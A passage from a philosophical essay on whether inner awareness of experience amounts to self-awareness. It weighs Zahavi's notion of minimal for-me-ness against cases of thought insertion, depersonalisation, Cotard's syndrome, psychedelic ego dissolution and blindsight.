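So Guillot and Zahavi largely agree about the patient, but they disagree about whether being aware of an experience from the inside is a way of being aware of *oneself*. Guillot points out that being aware of a table does not involve being aware of oneself, and sees no reason to assume that being aware of an experience does. Zahavi answers that the self, in its most basic form, just is the first-personal character of experience, so anyone aware of that character is aware of the self. His conclusion follows from this idea of the self, but the idea is unusual.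 People ordinarily say that they *have* experiences, and that a wonderful week in Venice is over while they themselves are still here. Guillot is right that Zahavi's idea needs an argument of its own. Zahavi has offered several. One is that it is hard to explain how I could ever pick out a body or a brain as myself if the self were entirely separate from experience.

#### How literally to take the patients

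Alexandre Billon, who thinks inserted thoughts lack ownership, says philosophers should take patients' reports at face value. Henriksen and Parnas (2019) disagree in *Experiences without for-me-ness*, and describe a patient who said he had long been depressed. When asked what he meant, he explained that he was worn out by constantly wondering why people say hello and why they shake hands with the right hand. He was not clinically depressed. A patient who says that a thought isn't hers may likewise not mean what a philosopher would mean by it.

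This is sensible advice, but it weakens the arguments on both sides. If we can't rely on "it isn't mine" as evidence that the patient has lost the sense of ownership, we should be just as careful with "it's in my mind" as evidence that she has kept it.

Another possibility is that an inserted thought lacks nothing that an ordinary thought has. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* bases its explanation on the idea that the brain constantly predicts what will come next. On this account, a badly predicted thought stands out, as an unexpected noise does, and the patient looks for an outside source. Zahavi and Kriegel allow for something like this when they suggest that patients may have a feeling of alienation that healthy people don't. This kind of explanation leaves open whether ordinary thoughts feel like one's own or merely don't feel like anyone else's.

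### Reports of nobody there

People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves, often during a severe depression. Guillot quotes one who said that a pain in part of the body "feels as if it were somebody else's pain". Another imagined watching life as if it were a film, and asked, "Who is watching the film?"

These people say "as if", and don't believe that the pain is someone else's. Patients with Cotard's syndrome, a rarer condition, do believe such things and may say they are dead or do not exist. Some avoid the word "I" and call themselves by a name or a nickname such as "Madam Zero". Guillot suggests that people with either condition lack both awareness of themselves and awareness that their experiences are theirs. They still feel the pain from the inside, which is why they can report it directly.

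A patient known as D.P. had a stranger and more limited problem. After he fell ill on a long flight, he complained of "double visions", though he saw single objects normally. He did not immediately recognise that he was the one seeing them, and needed a second step to do so. Timothy Lane argues that before this step, D.P.'s seeing was conscious but did not seem to belong to anyone. Henriksen and Parnas reply that it appeared to D.P. and to nobody else, and that it upset him enough to make him see a doctor. Neither point quite answers Lane, because D.P. could have been upset afterwards that he had not at first recognised who was seeing.

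Users of psychedelic drugs have reported more extreme experiences. In 2017 the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that LSD, psilocybin and mescaline can cause ego dissolution, in which people may lose even the most basic awareness of themselves. "There existed no one, not even me," said one user, who wondered whether it was still proper to say "I". Millière contrasted such users, who describe having no self, with patients who have inserted thoughts and are at least aware of those thoughts as alien to them.

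Reports of this kind also come from people who have not taken drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2018 review by Millière and colleagues among works claiming that both psychedelics and some kinds of meditation weaken the sense of ownership. Henriksen and Parnas quote an ancient Indian text, the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, which compares the soul's union with the eternal to a lump of salt melting in water. Metzinger, who denies that there are selves, has collected more than 500 meditators' reports of what he calls pure awareness. If some of these people really were awake and aware of nothing in particular, Zahavi and Kriegel are wrong that for-me-ness cannot occur without some other content.

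#### Remembering that nobody was there

An obvious objection to all such reports is that the drug user remembered the experience and described it afterwards, so it must have been someone's, and presumably his. Henriksen and Parnas stress that however remarkable these experiences are, they remain conscious and memorable, and appear only to the person who has them. Georges Dreyfus, a critic of the self whom Zahavi discusses, partly agrees. He says that when I remember an experience, I recall both what it was about and that it was given to me.

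The objection shows only that the experience was the drug user's, a claim Zahavi and Kriegel set aside as too obvious when they compared having an experience to riding a horse. They need to show that the experience *felt* like his at the time. A woman who finds a picture of a beach on her phone may be sure she took it, though she isn't in it. In the same way, the drug user could know that an experience was his because it is among his memories, even if it contained no sense of himself. Dreyfus himself thinks memory distorts the past a little when it presents an old experience as mine, since this suggests a self that has lasted from then until now.

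The reports are also weak evidence that for-me-ness can be absent. If it is as unobtrusive as Zahavi says, a man overwhelmed by LSD could easily have it and fail to notice, or notice and forget. Even healthy people who are paying close attention make mistakes about their own experience, as Schwitzgebel's playing card suggests. The reports do make it likely that the ordinary feeling of being oneself can fade or disappear while a person is still conscious, but they can't show whether something much fainter always remains.

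### A criterion that every experience meets

Zahavi accepts the first of these conclusions. He distinguishes a robust kind of for-me-ness, which includes what William James called the "warmth and intimacy" of one's own thoughts, from a minimal kind. He says the robust kind can be disturbed and perhaps completely absent. The minimal kind is just the fact that an experience is present to the person who has it in a way it is present to nobody else, and he thinks it survives in every case he has examined.

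It is hard to see what could count against the minimal claim, because a patient can say something about a thought only if the thought appeared to her. In *Phenomenally Mine*, Howell and Thompson (2016) try to separate the trivial versions of the idea from the substantial ones. They accept that people know their own experiences in a special way, but deny that this adds anything to how the experiences feel before people reflect on them.

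Zahavi and Kriegel answer that the minimal claim marks a real difference. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can respond correctly to things there. A woman with blindsight and a woman with normal sight may both register a lemon's colour and shape, but only the second has the lemon presented to her. They think for-me-ness also explains why we trust what people say about their own minds. If we doubt someone who says her arm hurts, we usually suspect that she is lying, not that she is mistaken.

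Zahavi also discusses the objection that a feature of everyone's experience can't be what makes me myself. He imagines a clone exactly like him in body and mind. An outside observer could tell them apart only by their positions in space. Zahavi himself couldn't confuse the two, because only one of the two streams of experience would appear to him.

He says that any full account of the self must also include the promises people make, the shame they feel, and the values they would be humiliated to see others trample on. The minimal self is only what a creature must have before it can have any of these.

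This defends the idea reasonably well as a claim about consciousness, but less convincingly as an account of self-awareness. The difference between the two women is that one is conscious of the lemon and the other isn't. Calling the first woman self-aware adds something only if we accept Zahavi's very thin notion of a self.

The minimal criterion separates people who are having experiences from those who are not, such as people in dreamless sleep or a deep coma. Nobody can meet it to a greater degree than anyone else. Colin meets it while he is interrupting, and Mrs M. met it while she was saying that the hand in her lap was her son's. Zahavi would say that Saks met it on the day her "me" became a haze, because she was the one who felt it happen. Someone else might say that she was losing her self-awareness that day, meaning the robust kind, and both could be right.
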